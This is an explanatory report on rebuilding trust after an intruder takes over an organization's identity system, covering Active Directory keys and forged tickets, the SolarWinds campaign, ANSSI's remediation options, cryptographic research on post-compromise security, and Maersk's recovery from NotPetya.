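# Rebuilding trust after total compromise of an organization's identity system

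## What an identity system does and what its total compromise means

An identity system is the directory, sign-on services, keys and administrators that together decide who may access what in an organization. A file server or payroll application usually keeps no passwords of its own. It relies on the identity system to confirm who a user is, then gives that user whatever access they are allowed. An intruder who controls the identity system can therefore enter every system that relies on it, and the organization can no longer tell the intruder from its own staff. Microsoft's *Recovering from systemic identity compromise* defines such an event as an attacker gaining a foothold in the administration of the identity infrastructure. From there, the attacker can create, change or delete identities and their permissions.

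### The directory and the machines that run it

In most large organizations the directory is Active Directory, a Microsoft product that holds the accounts, groups, machines and policies of an organization's own network. It is the most widely used system of its kind in the world, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

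Active Directory runs on domain controllers, servers that each hold a copy of the directory and answer login requests. With few exceptions, every copy includes the password hash of every user and machine. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that lets a computer check a login without storing the password itself. An intruder who copies the database from a single domain controller therefore has all the hashes. The six agencies treat this as the complete compromise of the domain, which is a group of accounts and machines in Active Directory. A forest is one or more domains that trust one another. Because of that trust, responders must assume that a compromise of one domain extends to the whole forest.

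Tier 0 means every account, machine and service that can take control of the identity system. Besides administrator accounts, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include the root certificate authority, the server that synchronizes accounts to the cloud, and the backup servers, since a backup of a domain controller holds the same password hashes as the machine itself. Few organizations have a full picture of these connections. An intruder with any ordinary account can read enough of Active Directory to look for weak points, and the agencies observe that intruders sometimes come to understand a directory better than its owners do.

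### One login and four secrets

When an employee signs in to a laptop, opens a file on the office network and then reads email hosted by a cloud provider, those actions depend on four different secrets.

The laptop turns the typed password into its hash and uses the hash to prove to a domain controller that the employee knows the password. The domain controller replies with a ticket, using the Kerberos protocol. The ticket names the employee and their groups, and by default it lasts ten hours. The domain controller encrypts it with the krbtgt key, a secret that each domain generates for itself and that no person uses to log in. When the employee opens the file, the laptop sends the ticket back to a domain controller, which decrypts it and issues another ticket for the file server, so the employee doesn't have to type the password again. The arrangement is safe as long as only the domain controllers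 hold the krbtgt key, which the six agencies call the root of trust for the domain.

Logging in to email works differently because the cloud provider can't check an ordinary Kerberos ticket from the office network. The organization has a tenant, which is its own separate area of the provider's identity service, with its own accounts, applications and settings. Administrators can set the tenant to accept logins verified by the organization's own sign-on server, an arrangement called federation. The provider redirects the employee's browser to the sign-on server, which checks the employee against Active Directory and writes a short statement of who the employee is, when they logged in and whether they passed a second check. A common format for the statement is SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language). The server signs the statement with a private token-signing key, and the provider verifies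 the signature with the matching public key.

The provider then gives the browser a session token, which the browser presents with each request so that the employee does not have to log in again for every message. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why large organizations favour signed tokens. A service can check a signed token without contacting a central server, which suits heavy traffic and logins across organizational boundaries. The drawback is that a token is hard to withdraw once someone has it. In September 2026, NIST released the report that followed the draft.

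An intruder who holds one of these secrets gains very different powers depending on which it is.

| Secret | Whom the holder can impersonate | Where | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password hash | One user or machine | Services that accept the hash itself as proof | A new password for that account |
| krbtgt key | Any user in the domain, and users who do not exist | Systems that rely on the domain's tickets | Re-keying the krbtgt key |
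| Token-signing key | Any user the sign-on server could vouch for | Every service that trusts the signature | Re-keying the token-signing key |
| Session token | One user | The services that accept that token | Expiry, or revocation where the service supports it |

Re-keying means replacing a secret with a new one and making the old one stop working. Administrators must replace the krbtgt and token-signing keys twice, because systems keep accepting the previous key for a time.

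Where NTLM, an older Microsoft login protocol, is still in use, an attacker can log in with a stolen password hash without working out the password. Even a long, unguessable password therefore gives no protection once its hash has leaked. But the attacker gains only that one account's permissions.

The krbtgt key has no such limit. Security staff call a ticket forged with it a golden ticket. An attacker who forges one chooses its contents, and can name an administrator, claim that the user belongs to groups they have never belonged to, or set a lifetime of ten years instead of ten hours. The token-signing key gives an attacker the same power over federated services. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that forged SAML tokens work against any resource that trusts the organization's certificate, whether on its own network or in any vendor's cloud.

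A stolen session token is less useful to an attacker than the signing key, but it is hard to cancel. One login can create many access tokens at different services, and the two NIST authors consider it extremely complicated, perhaps technically impossible, to revoke them all at once. They recommend that such tokens last no more than an hour, but that limit does little against an attacker who holds the signing key and can make a new token whenever the last one expires.

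### Why a second factor does not stop a forgery

Multi-factor login requires something more than a password, such as a code or a hardware key, before a domain controller or sign-on server issues a ticket or token. A forger skips this check by making the ticket or token directly. The file server or email provider that receives it doesn't perform the second check, even for honest users. It tests whether the ticket decrypts or the signature verifies, and a forgery made with the real key passes. Changing the impersonated user's password doesn't prevent this. A SAML statement can also include a claim that the user completed multi-factor login, and anyone who holds the token-signing key can write that claim into a forgery.

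As a partial defence, administrators can set Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service, to require its own second factor regardless of what the incoming statement claims. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that many other services have a similar setting. This protection helps against a forger who holds only the token-signing key, but much less against one who also administers the tenant and can turn it off.

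No software update can remove the problem, because the forgeries do not depend on a flaw in the protocol. According to the US National Security Agency advisory *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020), the security of federation in any cloud depends directly on trust in the on-premises components that check users and sign tokens. If an intruder controls one of those components, SAML still works as designed, but cloud services accept the intruder's forged tokens as valid.

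Forging these tokens can leave evidence, although Microsoft writes that an attacker can do it "without leaving any traces". A genuine federated login normally leaves one record at the sign-on server and another at the cloud service, while a forged token leaves a record only at the service. Similarly, a golden ticket produces a request for access to a server with no earlier login to match it. Defenders who keep and compare both sets of records may catch a forgery. But the six agencies caution that a careful intruder will imitate real tickets as closely as possible, so they want the krbtgt key changed after any suspected compromise, even if no one has found a forged ticket.

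### Three kinds of total loss

An intruder may destroy the directory, as the NotPetya malware did to the shipping company Maersk in 2017. This is a loss of availability, and people notice it almost at once because nobody can log in. If a clean copy of the directory survives, the organization can restore it and trust logins as much as it did before.

An intruder can also silently copy the directory's database or its keys and leave everything running. Employees log in as usual, and the domain controllers issue valid tickets without errors. But the organization can no longer trust this activity, because either an administrator or the intruder may be behind a login in the administrator's name, a new account or a change to a security policy. Restoring last week's backup doesn't solve the problem, since it may well contain the same krbtgt key and hashes that the intruder copied, and perhaps an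 account that the intruder added. To recover from the theft of the database, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call for a coordinated reset of every user's and every machine's password, and they add that full recovery may mean building a new domain and destroying the old one.

The stolen key may also belong to the cloud provider. In 2023, the group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to sign tokens and read government email with them. After such a theft, a login at the affected service doesn't prove who the user is, even if the customer's own directory is intact. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe a division of duties for cloud software in which the provider runs the core identity services, signs the tokens and keeps the infrastructure logs. The customer therefore has to wait for the provider to replace the key, and depends heavily on the provider's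 records to learn whether anyone used it.

These losses can happen together. An intruder with enough control over a domain controller to wipe it can generally also copy its database, so after a deliberate wipe, responders have to ask what data the intruder took first. A company that only restores its directory from backup has not addressed any data theft that preceded the wipe.

### SolarWinds and the call for full reconstitution

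Silent copying came to wide public attention in December 2020. SolarWinds, an American company, sold a network-monitoring program called Orion, to which customers commonly gave broad privileges. Intruders inserted malicious code into Orion's updates, which SolarWinds then signed and shipped. The US government later attributed the campaign to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Far fewer organizations suffered an intrusion than installed the malicious SolarWinds update. Wales (2021), in *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, testified to a US Senate committee as acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends federal civilian networks. Wales described the nearly 18,000 entities that had received the update, by SolarWinds' own count, as "exposed", and the much smaller number against which the intruders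 then used the back door as "compromised". CISA had by then confirmed that nine federal agencies and a number of private companies, mostly in information technology, were compromised.

The campaign matters for identity systems because of what the intruders did next, which CISA described in *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (alert AA20-352A, December 17, 2020). The intruders used their Active Directory privileges to obtain the victims' token-signing keys, then made tokens that gave them access to cloud email. They also added their own credentials to service principals, the identities that applications use in a tenant. In at least one case, CISA believed they had added a new federation trust, so that logins could come from a sign-on server the victim did not run. The security firm Volexity also found that they bypassed Duo, a multi-factor authentication product,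 with a secret key they had stolen earlier.

Removing Orion did not solve the whole problem, because attackers also used other ways in. CISA was investigating victims that had signs of forged SAML tokens but no affected copy of the program, and it traced some break-ins to guessed passwords and poorly protected administrator credentials. Wales told the senators about cloud intrusions that predated the malicious update and whose route was still unknown. The NSA dated SAML forgery even earlier, to at least 2017, in a passage that appears in Schneier on Security's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*.

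The alert set a low threshold for rebuilding an identity system. If an intruder had compromised administrator-level credentials, or if an organization found SAML abuse, repairing individual servers and accounts would probably not remove the intruder, and the organization should consider its entire "identity trust store" compromised. CISA wrote that recovery from a total identity compromise requires "a full reconstitution of identity and trust services". The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2020) quoted this passage the day after the alert appeared, so it was CISA's position from the outset. The alert's next sentence cited the skill of this particular adversary and called a full rebuild of the whole environment the safest action "in many cases". The alert required victims to reconstitute the identity system, but not to rebuild every machine.

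Before starting that work, a victim has to know how far trust extends. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* therefore opens with the trust boundaries between forests and domains and a list of every service that issues sign-on credentials.

CISA now files the alert as archived content that may not reflect current policy. In 2024, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners, including CISA, restated its central judgment in broader form. They described 17 techniques they had observed criminals and states using against Active Directory. They found that many kinds of persistence in Active Directory, meaning ways an intruder leaves behind to get back in, resist the usual clean-up. Skilled intruders may stay for months or years. Eviction, the coordinated removal of an intruder's access from all the systems that matter, can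 require anything from resetting every user's password to rebuilding Active Directory. The agencies reserve such measures for the most determined intruders.

An intruder can use computers' own passwords to keep access after a careful clean-up. Each computer in a domain has a password, which it is meant to change every 30 days. The computer starts that change itself, and Active Directory will accept a computer's password even if it is years old. An intruder who has the hash of a computer's password and interferes with the change can keep logging in as that computer after every employee has chosen a new password.

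## Choosing what to trust first and how much to rebuild

After losing control of its identity system, an organization has to issue new passwords and keys. Delivering them is harder than creating them, because the intruder may still control the network and the organization has so far recognized each person or machine only by the old passwords and keys. Cryptographers have studied an abstract version of this problem since the 1990s, and their results explain why recovery has to begin outside the compromised system.

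### Why new keys need an outside anchor

Canetti, Halevi and Herzberg (2000), in *Maintaining Authenticated Communication in the Presence of Break-Ins*, studied a network in which an attacker breaks into individual computers from time to time. During a break-in, the attacker learns all of the computer's secrets and may change them. The attacker can also read, alter, delete and insert messages between computers.

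Suppose that an attacker has copied a server's secrets and then lost access to the server. The server generates a new signing key and must announce it to the other computers. If it signs the announcement with its old key, the attacker can block that message and use the copied key to sign another that announces the attacker's own key. The other computers cannot tell this announcement from a genuine one. Signed confirmations from them do not help either, because the server would check the signatures against public keys in its own memory, which the attacker may have replaced during the break-in. If so, the attacker can impersonate each side to the other.

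Exchanging more messages over the same channel cannot show whether they come from the server or the attacker, because the attacker can produce any message that the server could. To rebuild trust, the organization needs to start from a trust anchor, which is a person, device, key or record that the attacker did not control.

The design by Canetti and colleagues anchors trust in a public key, stored in memory that nobody can alter after installation. The matching private key exists only as shares spread across all the computers, so only a large enough group of them can sign. At regular intervals, each computer generates a new key pair from fresh randomness and asks the group to certify it. The group issues at most one certificate per computer in each period, so an attacker cannot get a second one in the name of a computer that already has its own. A computer that fails to get its certificate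 raises an alarm so that a human operator can step in. The computers then replace their shares and erase the old ones.

The proof assumes that the attacker cannot change the recovery program, breaks into only a minority of the computers between two refreshes, and can tamper with only a limited number of connections. Total compromise of Active Directory violates the second assumption, because an intruder gains as many secrets from one ordinary domain controller as from all of them. The domain controllers therefore cannot restore trust by certifying one another, and the trust anchor has to come from outside the directory.

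### If the intruder misses one exchange

In some systems, an intruder who stops interfering, even briefly, can lose access. Garratt (2018) analysed this possibility, called post-compromise security, in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security*. Garratt had developed the concept with Katriel Cohn-Gordon and Cas Cremers. A protocol has this property if Alice still has some guarantee about her communication with Bob after Bob's secrets have leaked.

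If Alice and Bob keep no secrets from one conversation to the next, an attacker with Bob's long-term key can carry out the same computation as Bob. Garratt proved that no such protocol can recover from full theft of the key. Recovery becomes possible if each conversation produces a secret that they need for the next one. Let s₁ be the secret from their first conversation and x₂ a fresh secret that they agree on in their second. They compute the key for the second conversation as k₂ = F(x₂, s₁, 0) and the secret to keep for the third as s₂ = F(x₂, s₁, 1), where F is a one-way function that turns its inputs into a key.

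Now suppose that the attacker holds Bob's long-term key and s₁ but only records the messages in the second conversation, without altering them. Alice and Bob agree on x₂ through Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which keeps it secret from anyone who only listens. The attacker therefore cannot compute s₂, and so cannot take Bob's place in the third conversation, even though Bob is still using the stolen long-term key. The proof also requires that, for each party, the attacker did not have both the long-term key and the random numbers used in that exchange. To keep access, an attacker would have to attack immediately and continue attacking, according to Garratt's 2017 slides, *A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol*.

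A compromise is less severe if the attacker can use a key but not copy it. Organizations often keep important keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. Garratt showed that security can return once the attacker loses access to the module, if each signature must cover a fresh random challenge from the other side. Without the challenge, the attacker can still use signatures made during the break-in. A proposed design for TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic, had this weakness because servers signed temporary keys in advance. Similarly, an intruder who operated a certificate authority's module for a day may hold certificates valid for years, so responders need to know what the module signed as well as whether the key ever left it.

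In the simplest protocols that carry secrets forward, an attacker who briefly controls the network can leave the two sides with different stored secrets and permanently unable to communicate. Longer protocols avoid that failure, but people also lose phones and restore old backups, so most systems give them a way to reconnect. Cremers, Medinger and Naska (2024), in *Impossibility Results for Post-Compromise Security in Real-World Communication Systems*, proved that systems that tolerate lost data in certain ways cannot fully heal. In the Signal messaging app, a user who has lost the latest secrets can start a new session from the long-term identity key. An attacker with a copy of that key can do the same, even after the user's existing sessions have healed. Cremers, Medinger and Naska describe this as a design choice, not a bug.

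Active Directory does not recover this way either, because its most important secret, the krbtgt key, stays the same until an administrator changes it. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, warns in *Remediation of Active Directory Tier 0* (March 2025) that a copied krbtgt key can work on every service in the domain several years later. It adds that people other than intruders may have extracted the database containing the key, such as a former administrator, an auditor, or someone testing the strength of employees' passwords. Months without any sign of an intruder are therefore no reason to trust the domain's tickets again.

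### The first channel, machines and people

Before responders can plan anything, they need a way to talk that intruders can't monitor. Intruders often watch the response, according to ANSSI's *Managing the Remediation*. They have read the email of administrators and security staff and followed online crisis meetings. Several ransomware groups have published screenshots of responders' discussions in Teams and Slack. In some cases, intruders used an organization's own phone-management software to track the response on employees' phones.

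ANSSI therefore calls for storage and communication completely separate from the compromised system. A new cloud workspace does not qualify if people sign in to it through the old directory, and Microsoft advises victims to set up a separate tenant for the response. Office telephones usually run over the organization's main network, so ANSSI prefers mobile calls or applications with end-to-end encryption. Encryption does not hide who is talking to whom, so an intruder who sees the head of security suddenly start writing to an incident-response firm could infer that the intrusion has been discovered. ANSSI considers perfect security during a response impossible to sustain at an acceptable cost, and warns against letting excessive caution paralyze the work.

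Responders next need clean machines. ANSSI recommends that they ideally use new or reinstalled computers with no link to the compromised network. Where that isn't possible, it recommends extra monitoring, tighter settings and restricted communications. Reusing servers in Tier 0 adds a further risk, because an advanced intruder may have hidden persistence in their firmware. Even a new laptop can't serve as a trust anchor if its installation files came from a file server that the intruder controlled.

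Administrators need more tightly restricted computers than other responders do. When an administrator logs in, the computer keeps secrets in its memory that an intruder could recover, so one compromised laptop could expose a new Tier 0 password the day it is issued. For these workstations, ANSSI rules out personal devices, email and internet access, and requires encrypted disks. If one computer is used for both office work and administration, trusted separation must prevent any access from the office side to the administrative side.

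The organization then has to verify its employees' identities. ANSSI warns that without sufficient precautions, attackers may obtain credentials while people are enrolling in the response systems and log on in their place. It lets the organization choose the enrolment method, but the cryptographic results rule out several convenient ones. If an attacker controls an employee's old mailbox, they will receive any link sent there. Sending a code to a phone number in the directory is little better, because the attacker could have changed the number.

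Meeting the employee in person avoids both problems. A colleague who knows the employee confirms their identity, and the employee sets a new password or receives a hardware key at a clean machine in the same room. If an employee works far away, the organization can call them on a number from a record the intruder could not have altered, such as a paper contract, or send them to a local office where a manager knows them. Every part of the route has to be independent of the compromised system, so a phone call over the old network cannot independently verify a message sent over the same network.

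A large employer cannot do this for everyone in a day, so it makes sense to start with the few people who will hold Tier 0 accounts and let them enrol others. If two of them must approve each new administrator, one impostor among them cannot admit another alone. The shared signing key of Canetti and colleagues follows the same reasoning. Password resets need equal care. Cremers and colleagues studied messaging protocols, but their finding suggests a similar danger at a help desk. If the help desk will reset a password for any caller who knows a few personal details, an intruder who copied the personnel files can take over an account by phone, despite the careful enrolment.

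### Finding the limits of Tier 0

The organization must also work out which machines and accounts to rebuild. ANSSI starts a list with the domain controllers, then adds every account, machine or service that can take control of something already on the list. It repeats the second step until a full pass adds nothing.

Domain administrators can control the domain controllers, so their accounts belong to Tier 0. The workstations they log in from also belong there, because logging in leaves authentication data on them. Some domain controllers are virtual machines, which share a physical server under the control of software called a hypervisor. Anyone with sufficient privileges on the hypervisor can read a domain controller's disk or memory without logging in to it, so the hypervisor belongs to Tier 0 too.

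Physical servers often have a remote-management port, such as Hewlett Packard's iLO, that lets technicians operate the machine from elsewhere. An intruder could use it to retrieve directory data, so the port and its accounts go on the list. If the domain controllers run an antivirus program, its central console can execute code on them, so the console and its server must be included. Update servers can also run code on the machines they serve, so the list must include the update servers of every Tier 0 machine, not only those of the domain controllers.

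Each addition to Tier 0 again raises the question of what controls it. A technician may manage the hypervisor from an ordinary office laptop, using an account that nobody considers privileged. The account and the laptop both belong to Tier 0 until the organization removes that access. Job titles can also be misleading. In Active Directory, members of the built-in Backup Operators group can extract every privileged account's secrets from a backup, and members of the built-in Print Operators group can load printer drivers onto domain controllers.

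Once an organization has listed its Tier 0 systems, it usually has reason to shorten the list. ANSSI recommends aiming at first for a Tier 0 made up only of Microsoft components and adding exceptions only where necessary. Replacing a third-party antivirus program with the one built into the operating system, for example, removes the need for a separate console. If the domain controllers encrypt their backups before sending them to storage, the storage system no longer receives readable password hashes. Where the organization fears that an intruder could escape from a virtual machine into the hypervisor, ANSSI calls for separate hypervisors that host only Tier 0 machines.

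During an incident, staff are eager to install new security products, but these can add to what the team must protect. A monitoring program on the domain controllers, for example, may help detect the intruder, but its console then becomes part of Tier 0, and the team has to protect and administer it accordingly. In ANSSI's experience, a small Tier 0 is better than an accumulation of overlapping tools, which often add a lot of complexity but little security.

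### Four ways to rebuild

Once the organization knows the extent of Tier 0, it can clean the existing servers in place, rebuild through a pivot domain controller, or create a new forest. A pivot domain controller is a clean, isolated server. Responders copy the directory's data onto it, clean the data, and pass it on to new domain controllers. In a new forest, staff recreate accounts and permissions without importing the old directory. An organization that relies mainly on cloud services may instead move to a new tenant.

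| Option | Time | Disruption | What it carries over | Persistence that could survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean in place | Quick to start; repeated clean-ups can last months or years | Least at first | Servers, directory data and permissions | Anything responders have not found |
| Rebuild through a pivot | Days to weeks to prepare; hours to days to carry out | A planned shutdown, then perhaps weeks of faults | Directory data, after cleaning | Accounts, permissions or policies that the cleaning missed |
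| New forest | Central functions return fairly easily; full service can take much longer | Staff must correct permissions on every system | No old directory data | Malicious code on old computers and in old applications |
| New tenant | Migration can be fast; going back rarely is | Major changes to how people and applications work | Selected accounts, mail, files and applications | Links to the old directory; access granted to imported applications |

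Cleaning in place lets everyone keep working. In a more thorough version, responders reinstall the domain controllers one at a time while the others keep running, but ANSSI warns that the intruder may compromise each new server as it joins. ANSSI's *Managing the Remediation* recommends a simple clean-up of Tier 0 only for organizations that are very confident they have found every means the intruder has of keeping access. Few victims of a long, undetected intrusion will have grounds for such confidence. An organization that wrongly believes it has found everything may enter a cycle of clean-up and renewed compromise, which ANSSI compares to guerrilla warfare and says defenders never win.

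Building a new Active Directory forest avoids having to search the old directory for hidden changes, but each employee's account gets a new unique identifier, even if its name stays the same. Access to files, mailboxes and applications throughout the organization depends on these identifiers, so somebody has to correct the permissions everywhere. ANSSI has seen organizations of moderate size rebuild their central functions without much trouble and then struggle to return to normal. It advises building a new forest only for small or very well-controlled systems.

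That advice is more cautious than that of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who accept that recovery from a stolen database may require a new domain. The disagreement is about how reliably responders can clean the old directory data. A pivot preserves the identifiers and therefore the organization's ordinary permissions, but it can also preserve an ordinary-looking permission that the intruder added. For a large organization with thousands of applications, changing every identifier is probably worse than accepting that risk, as long as experts examine the data before it reaches the new servers. A small organization facing a skilled intruder has a much stronger case for starting again.

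A new tenant replaces only the cloud side of the identity system. If it accepts logins from the old sign-on server, or copies accounts from the old Active Directory, the intruder may be able to get into it too. ANSSI cautions that an emergency leaves little opportunity to analyse a change as large as a move to the cloud. An organization that was already planning the move is in a better position than one that first considers it during the incident.

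### Three scenarios for recovery

The choice also depends on how long the organization can do without its systems, which is for senior managers to decide. ANSSI's *The Keys to Decision-Making* (December 2023) sets out three scenarios for them.

Under "Restore mission-critical services as quickly as possible", responders build a small protected area around the services the organization cannot do without. They clean or reinstall those services, watch them closely, and accept that the rest of the network may remain compromised for a while. ANSSI reserves this course for extreme urgency, such as a threat to people, the nation's vital interests or the organization's survival. The technical plan includes changing the krbtgt key and removing known routes to Tier 0, but does not require new domain controllers. For Tier 0, this is therefore close to cleaning in place and carries the same risk that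 the intruder will return.

"Take back control of the IS" (the information system) restores roughly the previous network on top of a rebuilt Tier 0. Responders reinstall all the domain controllers and other Tier 0 machines from scratch, and a pivot is well suited to this. Elsewhere, they fix the weaknesses the intruder used and remove the back doors they find, without redesigning anything. Monitoring outside Tier 0 is intense at first, then falls to a level the staff can sustain. A later intruder may still find it easy to move between ordinary servers.

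In the third scenario, "Seize the opportunity to pave the way for enduring IS control", the organization rebuilds Tier 0, then works through the rest of the network sector by sector. It treats each sector as compromised and keeps it tightly isolated until staff have corrected its weaknesses, reviewed its design and connected it to the new monitoring. Even then, ANSSI accepts that some employees' computers will remain compromised, and concentrates on preventing intruders on those computers from reaching anything more important.

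A new forest or tenant could serve either of the two fuller scenarios, though neither requires one. An organization can also use the scenarios as successive phases. For example, a hospital might first reopen its emergency department in a protected area and rebuild Tier 0 a few weeks later. An organization that does this risks stopping after the emergency phase. ANSSI expects the quickest scenario to cost the least at first but a great deal overall, because further incidents follow, while the most thorough one costs more at first and pays off later. Its cost curves are illustrations without figures, so they support this general comparison but can't be used to set a budget.

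### What an old backup can still contain

ANSSI regards choosing the date of the backup to restore as an important decision, often one for the highest level of management. Older data is less valuable and needs a lot of updating, while the intruder may have altered recent data. To choose well, the organization has to know when the break-in happened. Its disaster-recovery plan may be of limited help, since most such plans do not account for an attacker who is still present during the recovery.

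Even a backup made before the intrusion can contain secrets that the intruder later copied. Suppose an organization backed up its directory in January. An intruder entered in March, copied the directory's database in April and added an administrator account in May. If nobody changed the krbtgt key between January and April, the backup contains the same key that the intruder copied. It also contains the hash of every password unchanged over those months. Restoring the backup removes the added account, but the intruder can still use the copied secrets.

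Restoring the backup can also make a stolen secret valid again. If administrators replaced the krbtgt key in June, the intruder's copy stopped working, but restoring the January backup would bring back the old key and make that copy work again. Canetti and colleagues faced the same problem in their own design, which depends on erasing old secrets completely, and noted that an automatic backup can undo the erasure. They thought offline tapes might be acceptable if the only threat was a break-in over the network, since such an attacker could not reach the tapes. That reasoning does not cover a secret the intruder copied before it went onto the tape, or one that was still in use when the intruder arrived.

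An old backup can be a useful trust anchor if the intruder had no chance to alter it. It records which accounts, groups and permissions existed before the break-in, so responders can compare it with the current directory to find suspicious changes. Administrators still have to replace the secrets in a restored directory before putting it back into service, even if the copy survived by luck, as Maersk's did.

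## Restoring a destroyed directory: Maersk after NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, malware destroyed almost every Windows computer at Maersk, a Danish company that was then the world's largest shipping line. It also destroyed all but one copy of the company's Active Directory, and staff rebuilt the directory from that copy. Several people who led or carried out the recovery have since described it publicly, which few victim organizations allow.

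### How one server infected a global network

The NotPetya malware was aimed at Ukraine. The United States, Britain and three allied governments later attributed it to the Russian military. The attackers took over the update system of M.E.Doc, a program that most companies operating in Ukraine used to file their taxes. A server in Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded the infected update on June 22, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), and the malware lay dormant there for five days.

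On June 26, a domain administrator logged on to that server, inventoried it and logged off. In a talk covered by Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019), Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, explained that the server was due to move to the cloud. The login left the administrator's credentials where NotPetya could take them.

When NotPetya began to spread the next day, it could enter a computer through a flaw in Windows or log in with stolen credentials. Banks said that Maersk had installed the update that fixed the flaw. The update could not stop a login with a domain administrator's credentials, however, and NotPetya reached 55,000 client computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes. Banks guessed that it would have hit only 400 to 500 machines if Maersk had not given its administrators permanent privileges. Sekurak's *Jak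 ransomware skutecznie przejął setki kontrolerów domen na świecie w jednej firmie* (2020) quotes Gavin Ashton, who was responsible for Maersk's identity and access management service, as calling the management of privileged access the fundamental risk that the company had failed to address.

Staff at headquarters ran down corridors unplugging computers. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), puts the time taken to disconnect the global network at about two hours, while Banks later put it at six to eight. By either estimate, most of the damage had happened before the network was disconnected. The infected screens displayed a ransom demand, but NotPetya was built to destroy data, and paying would not have brought it back. In a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), Banks recalled that Microsoft found a way to break the encryption,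 but only one machine at a time, which was too slow to be useful.

### Why 150 copies were not a backup

Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, each with its own copy of the directory, so staff could rebuild a failed one from any of the others. This works well when a fire or broken disk affects a single site. But Maersk's domain controllers all ran Windows, shared a poorly segmented network and had the same administrators. Malware that could destroy one could therefore destroy them all, which Maersk had not planned for.

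Maersk had backups of most of its other servers. NotPetya had not infected the storage network, although it had infected the server that held the index of backups. But "we had no copies of our Active Directory," said Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief in 2018, in a talk reported in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. Without the directory, staff could recover an application's data, but the application could not check who was allowed to use it.

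### One copy, in Ghana or Nigeria

The recovery team called Maersk's offices around the world to ask whether any domain controller had survived. One had, because a power cut took it off the network before NotPetya could reach it. The Ransomware Files, a podcast that interviewed Ashton and Bharat Halai, Maersk's former head of identity and access management, calls it the company's "sole surviving copy of Active Directory".

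Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* journalist who spent about nine months investigating NotPetya, says the controller was in Ghana. In an interview with Darknet Diaries, he said the connection from the Ghanaian data centre was too slow to send the data to England, where the recovery team was working. The Ghanaian staff did not have the visas to fly there, so they took the data to Nigeria and handed it to colleagues, who carried it to London.

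Maersk's own executives have named Lagos, in Nigeria. Powell named it at a shipping conference in June 2019, according to Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, and again that December. Banks gave much the same account in 2025, adding that the power cut lasted 48 hours and that Maersk's corporate jet collected both the hard drive and the local administrator who had removed it.

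Banks is the stronger witness of the two executives because he ran the company's technology during the attack, while Powell arrived a year later and must have heard the story from colleagues. Their accounts also differ. In Powell's, as told in The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, the server had a first-class seat on the next flight out. Steinberg and colleagues repeat the Ghana account, but they rely heavily on Greenberg's reporting, so they hardly count as independent confirmation.

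Greenberg's account can explain how Banks's arose. If the handover took place in Nigeria, an executive in Europe could easily come to remember Nigeria as the place where the copy survived. It is harder to explain why anyone would tell a story about Ghanaian visas if the disk had been in Lagos all along. Ghana therefore seems somewhat more likely, though Banks's details are specific enough to leave the matter open. The accounts agree that a power cut saved the controller and that somebody had to carry its data out by hand.

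### From one domain controller to a working company

Maersk had to restore its directory before most other systems. Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery Guide* describes how to recover from a failure that has disabled every domain controller. Administrators identify the problem and decide how to recover, then perform an initial recovery, redeploy the remaining domain controllers and clean up.

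Quest's *Why Active Directory phased recovery is the difference between hours and weeks* explains the two central steps. First, administrators restore one or a few domain controllers in each domain from backup, which is enough for people and applications to start logging in. They then create the rest by promotion, in which a newly installed server becomes a domain controller and copies the directory's data from a working one. Only the first few servers therefore depend on the old backup. Quest estimates that the first step takes roughly an hour, assuming the customer has prepared and bought Quest's recovery software.

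Maersk had not prepared for anything like this, but its staff followed a similar course. Quest, citing Ashton, reports that they restored the first domain controller on a Surface Pro 4, a Microsoft tablet. Banks called the recovered drive the "yeast" from which the network grew again.

Up to 600 people from Maersk and the consulting firm Deloitte worked at a time in the recovery centre in Maidenhead, west of London. They chose to reinstall infected computers instead of trying to clean and decrypt them, which Banks believes saved eight to ten days. Technicians prepared a new, clean version of Windows, and Maersk trained sales and support staff to install it. Maersk planned to send it out on USB sticks, but no shop had enough. It instead used the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to send the files to those companies' local offices, where people copied them onto sticks.

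The office telephones had also failed, and employees could not open the contact lists on their mobile phones, so Banks had an assistant write down telephone numbers on a sheet of paper. Employees set up WhatsApp groups on their own phones and ran much of the business through them. This was reasonable when the threat was malware, but it would have been riskier with a human intruder, who could have joined a group and claimed to be a colleague.

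Maersk restored its port operations first. Its ships could still sail and communicate, according to the company's *Cyber attack update* (2017), issued the day after the attack, but 17 of its 76 terminals could not process cargo normally. Booking systems, which bring in most of the shipping revenue, followed soon after. Employees got their personal computers back after nearly two weeks.

The best-known figure for the speed of Maersk's recovery comes from its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe. He said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days (Shepherd, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). He thought the job would normally take six months. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* instead gives five weeks for rebuilding the "entire technology estate".

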